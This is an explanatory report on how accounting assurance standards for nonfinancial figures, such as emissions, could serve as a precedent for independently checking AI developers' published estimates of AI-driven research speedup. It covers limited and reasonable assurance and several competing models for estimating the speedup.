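# Third-party assurance of companies' nonfinancial metrics as a precedent for checking claims that AI speeds up AI research

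## What an assurance engagement is

Companies publish many figures that are not in their financial accounts, such as an oil company's carbon dioxide emissions or a builder's injuries per million hours worked. Outsiders can rarely check these figures, because the meter readings and accident logs behind them stay inside the company. Many companies therefore pay an independent firm to examine a figure and issue a written conclusion on it. Accountants call this work an assurance engagement and whoever carries it out the practitioner.

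Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish estimates of how much AI speeds up their own research, and these estimates pose the same problem. Readers have no access to the developer's staff or records, so they must either trust the number or rely on someone with more access. Corporate reporting has formal rules for people in that role, and the rules are detailed enough that we can ask how a speedup claim would fare under them.

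### One emissions figure, step by step

The general standard is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which also writes the international standards for financial audits. It defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion that raises users' confidence in a piece of reported information. The framework behind the standard breaks an engagement into five elements. Masomo Msingi's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements*, a study publisher's copy of an older edition, lists them as a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and an assurance report.

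A hypothetical dairy company illustrates these roles. Its plants burn natural gas in boilers, and it wants to report its Scope 1 emissions, which the California Air Resources Board (CARB) defines as direct greenhouse gas emissions from sources that an organisation owns or controls. The dairy is the responsible party because the boilers are its own. The practitioner is the firm it hires. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to read the report, such as a bank that lends to the dairy or a supermarket that buys its milk. Under ISAE 3000, the dairy is also the measurer, who works out the figure, and the engaging party, who hires the practitioner.

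The underlying subject matter is the dairy's actual emissions. The criteria are the published rules for turning those emissions into a number, in this case the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard for emissions. They specify which plants and gases count and how to convert fuel into emissions. The dairy burned 20 million cubic metres of gas in the year, and each cubic metre gives off about 1.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the figure should be 38,000 tonnes. ISAE 3000 calls a figure produced this way the subject matter information, and the practitioner's conclusion covers only that figure, not the dairy's emissions in general.

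A misstatement is the difference between the reported number and the number the criteria would give if properly applied. Suppose the dairy forgets a leased plant that burned 2 million cubic metres of gas and reports 34,200 tonnes. That figure is correct if the criteria exclude leased plants, but if they include them, it is 3,800 tonnes too low, a tenth of the correct total. Omissions and honest mistakes both count as misstatements. A misstatement is material when it is large enough to change what the bank or the supermarket decides.

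The practitioner might look for such a gap by comparing the list of plants with the property register, checking the supplier's invoices against the boiler logs, and redoing the multiplication. ISAE 3000 requires evidence that is sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is good enough). If the invoices show more gas than the logs, the practitioner must work out which further checks would resolve the conflict. A practitioner who brings in a combustion engineer must first evaluate that engineer's competence and objectivity.

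The engagement ends with a written report, in which the practitioner either gives a positive opinion that the figure is right in all material respects (reasonable assurance) or makes the weaker statement that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error (limited assurance). A practitioner who cannot obtain the evidence needed for the chosen level of assurance must qualify the conclusion or, if that is not enough, decline to give one or resign.

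Before any of this work begins, the practitioner must decide whether to accept the engagement. ISAE 3000 allows this only if the criteria are suitable and available to the users, the practitioner expects to get the evidence, and the engagement has a rational purpose. If the client writes a restriction on access into the contract, and the practitioner believes it will make a conclusion impossible, the practitioner must refuse the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires them to accept it. AI developers guard their research methods closely, so this rule would become an issue early in any engagement on a speedup claim.

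### Checking a number and producing one

The dairy measured its own figure and the practitioner checked it, which ISAE 3000 calls an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement the practitioner does the measuring, so its own staff would read the meters, apply the conversion factor and publish the 38,000-tonne figure with their report. The requirements of ISAE 3000 address attestation engagements, but practitioners may adapt them for direct ones.

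Assurance on corporate reports is overwhelmingly attestation, because the company already has the data and either must or wants to report it. Attestation also means that both the company and the practitioner examine the number, whereas in a direct engagement the practitioner produces the figure and has no one else's to question. Direct measurement still makes sense where the company has no reliable method of its own, or where users distrust the method it chose.

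An outside evaluator could do either kind of engagement to check a claim about research speed. Reviewing a developer's survey data and recalculating the published estimate is close to attestation. The evaluator can conclude that the developer applied its stated method correctly, but that doesn't show the method was good. Timing the developer's engineers on similar tasks with and without AI is closer to a direct engagement, and lets the evaluator report what a different method gives.

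A third type of job, agreed-upon procedures, looks similar from outside but gives no assurance. The client and practitioner agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner reports what each one found. For example, the report might say that forty invoices were compared with the ledger and two differences were found. The practitioner draws no overall conclusion, so readers must decide what the differences mean. ISAE 3000 expressly excludes this work from assurance, along with consulting. Much of what companies advertise as independent verification would probably count as agreed-upon procedures or consulting under the standard.

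### Which standard would govern a speedup claim

ISAE 3000 has applied to assurance reports since 15 December 2015 and covers all assurance except audits and reviews of historical financial information. In practice it has been used mainly for sustainability figures. The accountancy firm MHA describes it as the standard that practitioners mostly use for such figures, and France, Italy and Spain based their national standards on it. The IAASB added a specialised standard for greenhouse gas statements, ISAE 3410, which practitioners apply in addition to ISAE 3000.

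The board's first standard written for sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, covers all sustainability information, including emissions. The IAASB's fact sheet *Sustainability Assurance ISSA 5000* states that the standard applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, though practitioners may use it earlier. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, that means the report covering 2027. The IAASB intends to withdraw ISAE 3410 when ISSA 5000 takes effect. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) confirms that ISAE 3000 will then apply only to information that is neither historical financial information nor sustainability information.

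American accountants have their own attestation standards, set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Under these standards, an examination gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance. The remaining type of engagement is agreed-upon procedures. The IAASB places these outside assurance, but the AICPA counts them as attestation engagements, so an American "attestation report" may contain no conclusion.

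Engineering consultancies and certification bodies often instead follow ISO 14064-3, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization that covers only greenhouse gas statements. It uses "verification" for checking past emissions and "validation" for checking the assumptions behind projected emissions.

Most of these standards don't cover a speedup claim. The claim is not historical financial information, which ISAE 3000 defines as information in financial terms that comes mainly from a company's accounting system. ISAE 3410 and ISO 14064-3 don't apply because the claim has nothing to do with greenhouse gases. Nor is a measure of how fast researchers work sustainability information, the subject of ISSA 5000, in any ordinary sense. The IAASB's examples of that standard's topics are climate, biodiversity, human rights and labour practices. However, the standard lets companies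 decide what their stakeholders need to know, so a developer could conceivably include a speedup figure in its sustainability report as a sign of a risk that its board has to govern. It would then be hard for a practitioner to decide whether the figure counts as sustainability information.

That leaves ISAE 3000, or the AICPA standards if an American accounting firm does the work. Both are general enough to cover the claim, but neither contains a rule for calculating the figure. ISAE 3000 sets out how to check a number against suitable criteria, but the criteria have to come from another source, such as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol in the dairy's case.

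The practitioner need not be an accountant. ISAE 3000 allows other competent practitioners to claim compliance if they follow ethics and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the accounting profession's. The person in charge must also have extensive training in assurance and know the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion. ISSA 5000 allows non-accountants on similar terms. An organisation that evaluates AI models could in principle carry out an ISAE 3000 engagement on a speedup claim, but it would first have to put such rules in place and acquire the assurance training. An accounting firm already has both, but would need to bring in outside expertise on AI research.

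### Where the law requires assurance

The IAASB observed in January 2025 that most jurisdictions that required assurance of sustainability reports, or planned to, were starting with limited assurance and intended to move to reasonable assurance over time. The European Union has since abandoned its plan to move to reasonable assurance.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), part of the Omnibus simplification package, amended the EU's rules on sustainability reporting in February 2026. Reporting is now compulsory only for companies with more than 1,000 employees on average and a net turnover above EUR 450 million. These companies must still obtain limited assurance, according to Accountancy Europe (2026). The European Commission has until 1 July 2027 to adopt a standard for limited assurance, nine months longer than before. In the meantime, practitioners can use guidelines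 that Europe's audit oversight bodies issued in September 2024, according to Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized*. The earlier law had also empowered the Commission to adopt reasonable assurance standards by October 2028 if a feasibility study supported them. The new directive removes that step to spare companies the cost.

One of the directive's recitals would let companies leave out trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, information that could seriously prejudice their commercial position. The omissions would be subject to assurance, so a practitioner would check whether the company was entitled to withhold the information from the public. AI developers would certainly want a similar exemption, and it seems sensible to attach the same condition.

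Many companies already publish assured reports under the European rules. EFRAG, which drafts the EU's reporting standards, based its latest study of reporting practice (2026) on 905 assured statements for the 2025 financial year.

California's SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions, and it will later require assurance of those reports. The first reports, on Scope 1 emissions and on Scope 2 (emissions from the electricity, steam, heat or cooling that a company buys), were due on 10 November 2026. Miller Nash's *CARB Adopts Initial Regulations for SB 253 and SB 261* explains that the regulator, CARB, did not ask for assurance on them. Reports due in 2027 need limited assurance on both scopes, but BDO's *California Rulemakers Provide Updates on Senate Bills (SB) 253 & 261* says CARB was still working on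 which assurance standards to recognise. Reasonable assurance is required from 2030, according to Terrascope's *SB 253 Compliance Roadmap*.

Whether that timetable holds depends partly on the courts. On 9 November 2026, the day before the deadline, a federal appeals court declined to block the Scope 1 and 2 requirements but found the Scope 3 requirement, which covers emissions elsewhere in a company's value chain, likely unconstitutional. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the lower court must still decide whether the rest of the law can stand without Scope 3. If it cannot, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements would fall too, and presumably the assurance duty with them. The judges declined to block Scope 1 and 2 reporting because it covers facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment. A speedup figure is also about a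 company's own operations, but it is much less clearly a fact than the amount on a gas bill.

Australia has kept its plan to move from limited to reasonable assurance. Under *ASSA 5010* (2025), a standard from the country's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), a company's first mandatory climate report needs limited assurance on governance, parts of its strategy, and Scope 1 and 2 emissions. In the second and third years the whole report needs limited assurance, and from the fourth year the auditor must give reasonable assurance on all of it. The largest companies started with financial years from January 2025. For their years ending in December 2026, APESB's *Summary of Sustainability Reporting, Assurance and Ethics Requirements in Australia* (2025) shows limited assurance on some disclosures and none on Scope 3. These companies will need reasonable assurance for financial years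 that begin from July 2028. Australian practitioners already use a local version of ISSA 5000, which the AUASB applied to periods from January 2025, almost two years ahead of the international date.

The United States has no federal counterpart. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) voted three to two to adopt a climate disclosure rule that would have required larger listed companies to obtain assurance on material Scope 1 and 2 emissions. It suspended the rule a month later, when opponents sued. The commission stopped defending the rule in March 2025 and proposed on 29 May 2026 to rescind it entirely (SEC, *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). The rule had never gone into effect (Venable, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026).

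Most large companies obtain assurance, many of them without any legal duty to do so. The latest count, *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026), by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the AICPA and its British partner institute, covers the reports of some 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions. For 2024, 75 percent had assurance on at least some of their sustainability disclosures, up from 73 percent a year earlier, and most of that assurance was limited. A company is included in the 75 percent even if it had only a single emissions figure checked. Audit firms carried out 59 percent of the engagements worldwide but only 32 percent in the United States, and other practitioners carried out the rest.

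## What a speedup claim measures

The dairy's figure of 38,000 tonnes has a definite meaning because the Greenhouse Gas Protocol specifies what the company must count. AI developers have no agreed rules for measuring research speed. They and their critics use "speedup" and "uplift" for several quantities, and one can be large while another has barely changed.

### One researcher's day

Suppose that before AI, a researcher spent four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and four on other work, such as reading, planning and meetings. She now hands the coding to an AI agent, a program that writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision, and it takes half an hour, an eightfold speedup on that task. The same day's work now takes four and a half hours, so her overall output per hour is only 1.78 times what it was.

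Her manager might instead count the code she merges into the company's shared codebase. If the agent writes long-winded programs, or she has it build tools that nobody needs, the amount of merged code can rise eightfold without any more research getting done.

The company as a whole cares about how fast research moves with the same staff and computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, and the chips this requires are scarce, so a lab whose staff produce ideas twice as fast may not find improvements twice as fast. Outsiders mostly see the growth rate of model capabilities, or how quickly test scores rise from one model to the next. That rate also rises when a company hires more people, buys more chips or has a good idea, so it could double without any help from AI.

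Small differences in wording change even the simplest of these figures. "Four times faster on half the job" can mean a total speedup of 2.5 or 1.6, depending on whether "half" refers to the working day with AI or without it. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours a day at four times the normal speed and spends the other four hours in meetings. METR puts the total speedup at 2.5, because the same work without AI would have taken 16 hours of coding and four of meetings. But if coding filled half the day before AI, quadrupling its speed cuts an eight-hour day to five hours, a speedup of 1.6.

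The calculation also assumes that the researcher would have done all that coding by hand. METR (2026), a survey of technical workers, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical academic who uses AI to build a small website in four hours, a tenth of the working week. The website would have taken 30 times as long without AI, so the week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks. But the academic would never have built the website by hand and gains little from having it. METR therefore separates speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) from value (how much more useful work a person delivers with it).

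### What developers have published

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most direct estimates. Each major model comes with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, and several of these cards include staff surveys.

In November 2025, Anthropic had 18 technical staff try Claude Opus 4.5 on their own research tasks for more than two hours and then estimate how much more productive it made them. The median estimate was a gain of 100 percent, or twice the output, and the mean was 220 percent. Most of the 18 were among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The estimates also informed safety decisions, because Anthropic had decided in advance that a median below three times the output would count as evidence that the model could not automate a junior researcher's job.

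In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Opus 4.6 and deliberately included people who were not heavy users. Their estimates ranged from 30 to 700 percent. The median was again 100 percent, but the mean fell to 152 percent. The change of respondents is a much more likely explanation for the drop than the newer model being less helpful, and Anthropic itself points to the earlier focus on "superusers".

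The same survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, either already or with three months of extra tooling. Five of the 16 respondents first answered yes. Anthropic contacted all five, found that they had either misread the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as zero out of 16. The card mentions no such conversation with the 11 who had answered no, and rechecking only the answers on one side can shift a result even when every conversation is honest.

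The best-known figure came in April 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain over working without AI. The figure is a geometric mean of survey answers, which gives a few very high answers less weight than an ordinary average would. The card doesn't include the survey question or the number of respondents.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how far AI already develops AI, describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people across the company's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic says the true gain was probably somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

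The essay also says that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere it uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so the two baselines should give somewhat different multiples. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

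Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were evidently useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because it would not otherwise have had an engineer do the work.

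The same essay reports a fiftyfold speedup in how fast a program runs, not in how fast people work. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Mythos Preview made the program about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the result depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves.

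OpenAI has mostly reported measures of activity. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had also grown. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind these measures.

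OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports an even larger number. Median use of the company's coding agent in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. This number counts the text that the agents produced, so it is closer to a measure of the resources used than of the research completed.

### Can staff judge their own speedup?

The fourfold figure is based on people's estimates of how they would have done without AI, and METR has the best evidence on how reliable such estimates are.

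*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Outside experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and those in machine learning 38 percent.

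The AI tools of that time are long out of date, so the slowdown is not evidence of how current tools affect speed. The programmers' misjudgment is still relevant, because they were skilled and had just done the work, yet got even the direction of the effect wrong. Anthropic's staff know their tools far better than those programmers did and might judge better, but nobody has published a test of that.

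METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (about 1.2 times as fast), with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, and both intervals include zero.

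METR considers these results weak evidence and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Many programmers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. It gets harder to find people who will work without AI for comparison as AI becomes more useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Participants who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

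Surveys avoid that difficulty but bring back the problem of self-reports. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents were hardly a random sample. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

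METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents estimated speed rather than value, picturing how long their current tasks would take without AI. Anthropic's March poll tried to prevent this by referring to projects that staff would have worked on anyway, but it is hard to know whether busy people kept to that condition. METR recommends that companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers instead of individual staff.

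Logs of actual work are another source. In January 2026 METR collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each job. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because the sessions leave out work that people do without AI. The sessions also include work of little value. For one staff member, work that would not have happened without AI made up about 47 percent of the estimated hours in a sample. According to METR, an earlier Anthropic staff survey found that the share of such work was 27 percent.

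A fourfold speedup is therefore believable as an estimate of time saved on tasks, but it is probably too high as a measure of how much more useful research each person delivers.

### From faster coding to faster research

The eightfold rise in merged code doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but someone still has to convert it into research. Thomas Kwa of METR attempted this in a July 2026 note, which gives his own view and from which some colleagues dissent. He uses a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs, here coding and everything else:

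U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U, the researcher's speedup, is how many times as much research value one person now produces. β (beta) is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. g is how many times as much code a person now writes per hour. σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. At σ = 0 it can't, because every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. The higher σ is, the more a researcher gains by moving time into coding. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that researchers divide their time optimally.

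Suppose coding was half the work (β = 0.5) and an hour of coding now produces eight times as much (g = 8). At σ = 0, the bracket is 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 = 0.5625 and the outer exponent is −1, so U = 1/0.5625 ≈ 1.78. This is the speedup for the researcher whose workday shrinks to four and a half hours. At σ = 2, the bracket is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 = 4.5 and the outer exponent is 1, so U = 4.5. The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but U approaches g^β = √8 ≈ 2.83 as σ approaches 1.

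The same eightfold gain in coding makes research anywhere from 1.78 to 4.5 times faster, depending on σ, which nobody has measured directly. The difference comes from how researchers use their time. With σ = 0, a researcher ends up coding for about 11 percent of the day because her other work limits her pace, while with σ = 2 she codes for 89 percent of it.

Anthropic's eightfold figure is M, Kwa's symbol for the increase in total merged code, rather than g. Merged code is code per hour multiplied by hours spent coding, so M is larger than g if staff now spend more of the day coding and smaller if they spend less. The table shows how much this matters when coding was half the work.

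| σ | Research speedup if staff write 8 times as much code per hour | Hourly coding speedup needed to merge 8 times as much code | Research speedup if staff merge 8 times as much code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 23.3 | 2.75 |
| approaching 1 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.8 | 2.91 |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, staff would have moved their time elsewhere, so it would take an enormous hourly gain to produce eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they would have moved into coding, and a modest hourly gain would be enough. The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly when merged code has risen about eightfold. The top row is impossible because code that has to stay in proportion to other work could at most double. So total code is a better starting point than hourly speed for Kwa's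 purpose, provided a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

Kwa doubts that it is. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers using AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for their tasks. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, a figure he calls sketchy, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold. With that smaller rise, a version of the formula in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code gives a research speedup of 1.84 to 2.08. Staff may also be producing code of little use, or writing more code because it has become fun. He still thinks a speedup above two is likely, and his central estimate is about 2.5.

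His colleague Nate Rush, who also worked on the 2025 trial, objected to concluding so much from a single metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, well short of double. Rush also questioned whom the figure covers. Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months, so the average can change when the mix of contributors changes. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement with data it already holds, such as how its staff divide their time and how much code they later delete.

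### From faster researchers to faster progress

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic estimated that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported would speed up overall progress less than twofold, because new ideas also need computing power for testing. Its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace, two years of progress in one, as a threshold for serious risk. Anthropic estimated that reaching that threshold through productivity alone would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one staff reported, but the card does not show the calculation.

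Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised both numbers in April 2026. Its first complaint, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that Anthropic never explained what "productivity uplift" meant. On a strict reading, the company would be equally well off if it lost AI but every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. On a looser reading, staff would need four times as long to do their present tasks without AI. Having four times as many employees is different from either, and would be worth much less than having the same employees work four times as fast, because large teams divide work badly.

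Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the figure for the strict version was about 1.55. A true fourfold speedup would have alarmed Redwood and moved its median forecast for fully automated coding from four years away to about 1.3 years. Redwood complained that almost no details were public about the survey, which was practically the only direct evidence about a model that outsiders couldn't use. It suggested that a third party interview or survey the staff instead.

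Redwood's second complaint is about inferring faster AI progress from faster staff. Redwood assumes that the pace of research grows with labour speed to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. With the same computing power, staff who work four times as fast then speed up research 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to such research and the remaining third to ever larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast (two thirds of 2.15, plus one third).

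By this calculation, a 5.3-fold labour speedup would double progress, far less than the roughly fortyfold speedup that Anthropic's estimate implies. Redwood says its exponents are uncertain and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. Those values would turn the fourfold labour speedup into progress 1.3 or 2.1 times faster, and the higher figure exceeds Anthropic's threshold. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish its model or let a third party review it privately, which is close to asking for assurance.

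Under Kwa's simplest case and Redwood's constants, merging eight times as much code makes each researcher 2.83 times as productive. That makes research 1.77 times as fast and overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. A critic could reject the assumptions behind each step, but it is consistent to accept both the eightfold increase in code and the 1.5-fold speedup in progress.

Capabilities can also grow faster for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score and compared how fast its models' scores rose before and after a chosen date. They rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast afterward, depending on which of three dates it chose. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. It traced the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers,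 who said in interviews that they had made those advances without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details are sensitive, and it gave outside reviewers more of those details.

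## Limited and reasonable assurance

The dairy can pay for reasonable assurance, which matches the level of a financial audit, or limited assurance, which involves less work and costs less. Both can end in a clean report, so a reader deciding how far to trust the figure has to find out which level the dairy paid for and what the practitioner did.

### How the standards define the two levels

Limited and reasonable assurance differ in how far the practitioner reduces engagement risk, the chance of giving a clean conclusion on materially misstated information. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), a national edition of the IAASB's text, defines a reasonable assurance engagement as one in which the practitioner reduces this risk to "an acceptably low level". In a limited assurance engagement, the remaining risk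 is higher but still acceptable in the circumstances. ISAE 3000 defines the two levels in almost the same words.

Reasonable assurance still falls short of certainty, because the practitioner tests only some of the records, the company's own checks can fail, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

For limited assurance, the practitioner must plan enough work to reach a "meaningful" level of assurance, which under ISSA 5000 means that it will probably raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Any level from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance counts as limited. Practitioners use professional judgment to choose a level in this range and ordinarily can't quantify it. Two companies can therefore publish identically worded conclusions even if their practitioners did very different amounts of work.

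The right level of assurance depends partly on the harm a wrong conclusion could do. Sometimes the consequences are so serious that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful. A bank that lends to a dairy can probably accept limited assurance on the dairy's emissions figure. Limited assurance on a speedup claim is harder to defend if the developer uses the claim to decide what safety measures a model needs.

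A company can also buy both levels at once, which the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) calls a combined engagement. The practitioner obtains reasonable assurance on some information and limited assurance on the rest, and puts both conclusions in one report. The dairy might choose reasonable assurance for its own boilers, where it has invoices and meters, and limited assurance for the emissions of the farms that supply its milk.

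### One missing plant, two practitioners

Suppose again that the dairy has left out its leased plant and reports 34,200 tonnes instead of 38,000. One practitioner examines the figure to give limited assurance, and another to give reasonable assurance.

Both practitioners begin by considering where the figure could be wrong. For limited assurance, the practitioner assesses the risk for the disclosure as a whole, here the Scope 1 total. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must assess the risk separately for each assertion. Assertions are the things a figure implies, for example that every plant is in the total, or that the fuel quantities are accurate. A practitioner who has to consider completeness separately is more likely to ask whether any plants are missing. For reasonable assurance, interviews with staff are ordinarily not enough even for this first assessment.

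The practitioner next considers internal control, the company's system for preventing and catching errors. As one control, an engineer at the dairy might compare the list of plants with the property register every January. For limited assurance, the practitioner can learn about the system by asking people. They must understand how data moves from the plants into the report, and what the company's risk assessment and monitoring have found. They need to examine individual controls only if they plan to test them.

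In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner must evaluate whether that risk assessment and monitoring suit the dairy, and whether its management has created a culture of honesty. They must also identify the controls that matter most to the figure, including those over the computer systems behind it. For each control, they must evaluate the design and confirm that the dairy has put it into practice, which takes more than asking. They should therefore discover if the engineer's January comparison exists only in a manual.

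Because a control can exist and still fail for part of the year, a test of controls examines how people applied the control at the relevant times, how consistently they did so, and who did it. At the reasonable level, the practitioner must run such tests wherever direct checks of the figure can't provide enough evidence, as could happen if sensors send gas readings straight into the reporting system and leave no paper record. At both levels, practitioners may rely on an earlier year's tests if nothing relevant has changed, but they must repeat the tests at least every third engagement, and every time if the risk is near the top of the range. A figure without errors doesn't show that the controls work, since there may have been no errors for them to catch.

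Managers can bypass even good controls. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must always treat this as a high risk of fraud, test the adjustments that management made while assembling the figures, and ask the staff involved about anything unusual. For limited assurance, the practitioner must ask management about material adjustments and consider whether to do more. If the finance director cut the total by 2,000 tonnes the week before publication, the practitioner would hear an explanation under limited assurance but would also need evidence for it under reasonable assurance.

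Both practitioners must trace the published figure back to the underlying records. For every risk near the top of the range, the practitioner giving reasonable assurance must also look directly for errors in the figure and consider asking outsiders for confirmation. For example, the gas supplier could list how much it delivered to each of the dairy's addresses, which might immediately reveal the leased plant.

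Analytical procedures compare the reported figure with what the practitioner would expect from other data. Suppose last year's total, which included the leased plant, was 38,400 tonnes. Production has stayed flat, and the dairy has replaced a few old boilers, which should save about 1 percent of its gas. For limited assurance, the practitioner may check only whether emissions moved in the expected direction. They fell, as expected, so 34,200 tonnes passes. For reasonable assurance, the expectation must be precise enough to reveal a material error. The practitioner would expect about 38,000 tonnes, notice the gap of 3,800, and have to investigate it by questioning management and obtaining further evidence. If a practitioner providing limited assurance did notice the gap, they would have to ask management about it and then decide from the answer whether to do more work.

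The requirements set no minimum number of site visits at either level, but a visit can add to the work in a limited engagement. ISSA 5000 gives the example of a practitioner who visits a site and sees a possible source of emissions that is missing from the company's figures. A practitioner on a limited engagement who found the leased plant this way would have to pursue it. Once they believe the figure may be materially wrong, they must keep working until they can conclude either that a material error is unlikely or that there is one. This work can extend to the procedures used in a reasonable engagement. If they still can't tell, they have a scope limitation.

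The practitioner needs access to the evidence in both limited and reasonable assurance engagements, even if a limited engagement uses less of it. An AI developer could not justify withholding survey responses by saying it had asked only for limited assurance.

The two levels also treat estimates differently, which matters a great deal for speedup claims. The limited practitioner evaluates whether the company followed the criteria, whether its method is appropriate and consistently applied, and whether any changes since last year make sense. The reasonable practitioner must also do at least one of the following:

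- test the method, the assumptions and the data behind the estimate;
- develop an independent estimate or range for comparison;
- obtain evidence from events up to the date of the report.

A practitioner giving limited assurance on Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure could ask whether a staff survey is an appropriate method and whether the company averages the answers the same way each time. For reasonable assurance, a practitioner who tested the estimate would also have to evaluate the assumption that staff can judge their own speedup, and it would be hard to ignore that programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged theirs. A practitioner giving limited assurance may evaluate that assumption too, but doesn't have to.

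### Engagement risk in numbers

ISSA 5000 divides engagement risk into three parts. Inherent risk is the figure's susceptibility to material error before any controls. Control risk is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent such an error or correct it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the practitioner's procedures miss it, and it is the only part that the practitioner directly influences. Auditors often express the relationship as a product:

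engagement risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

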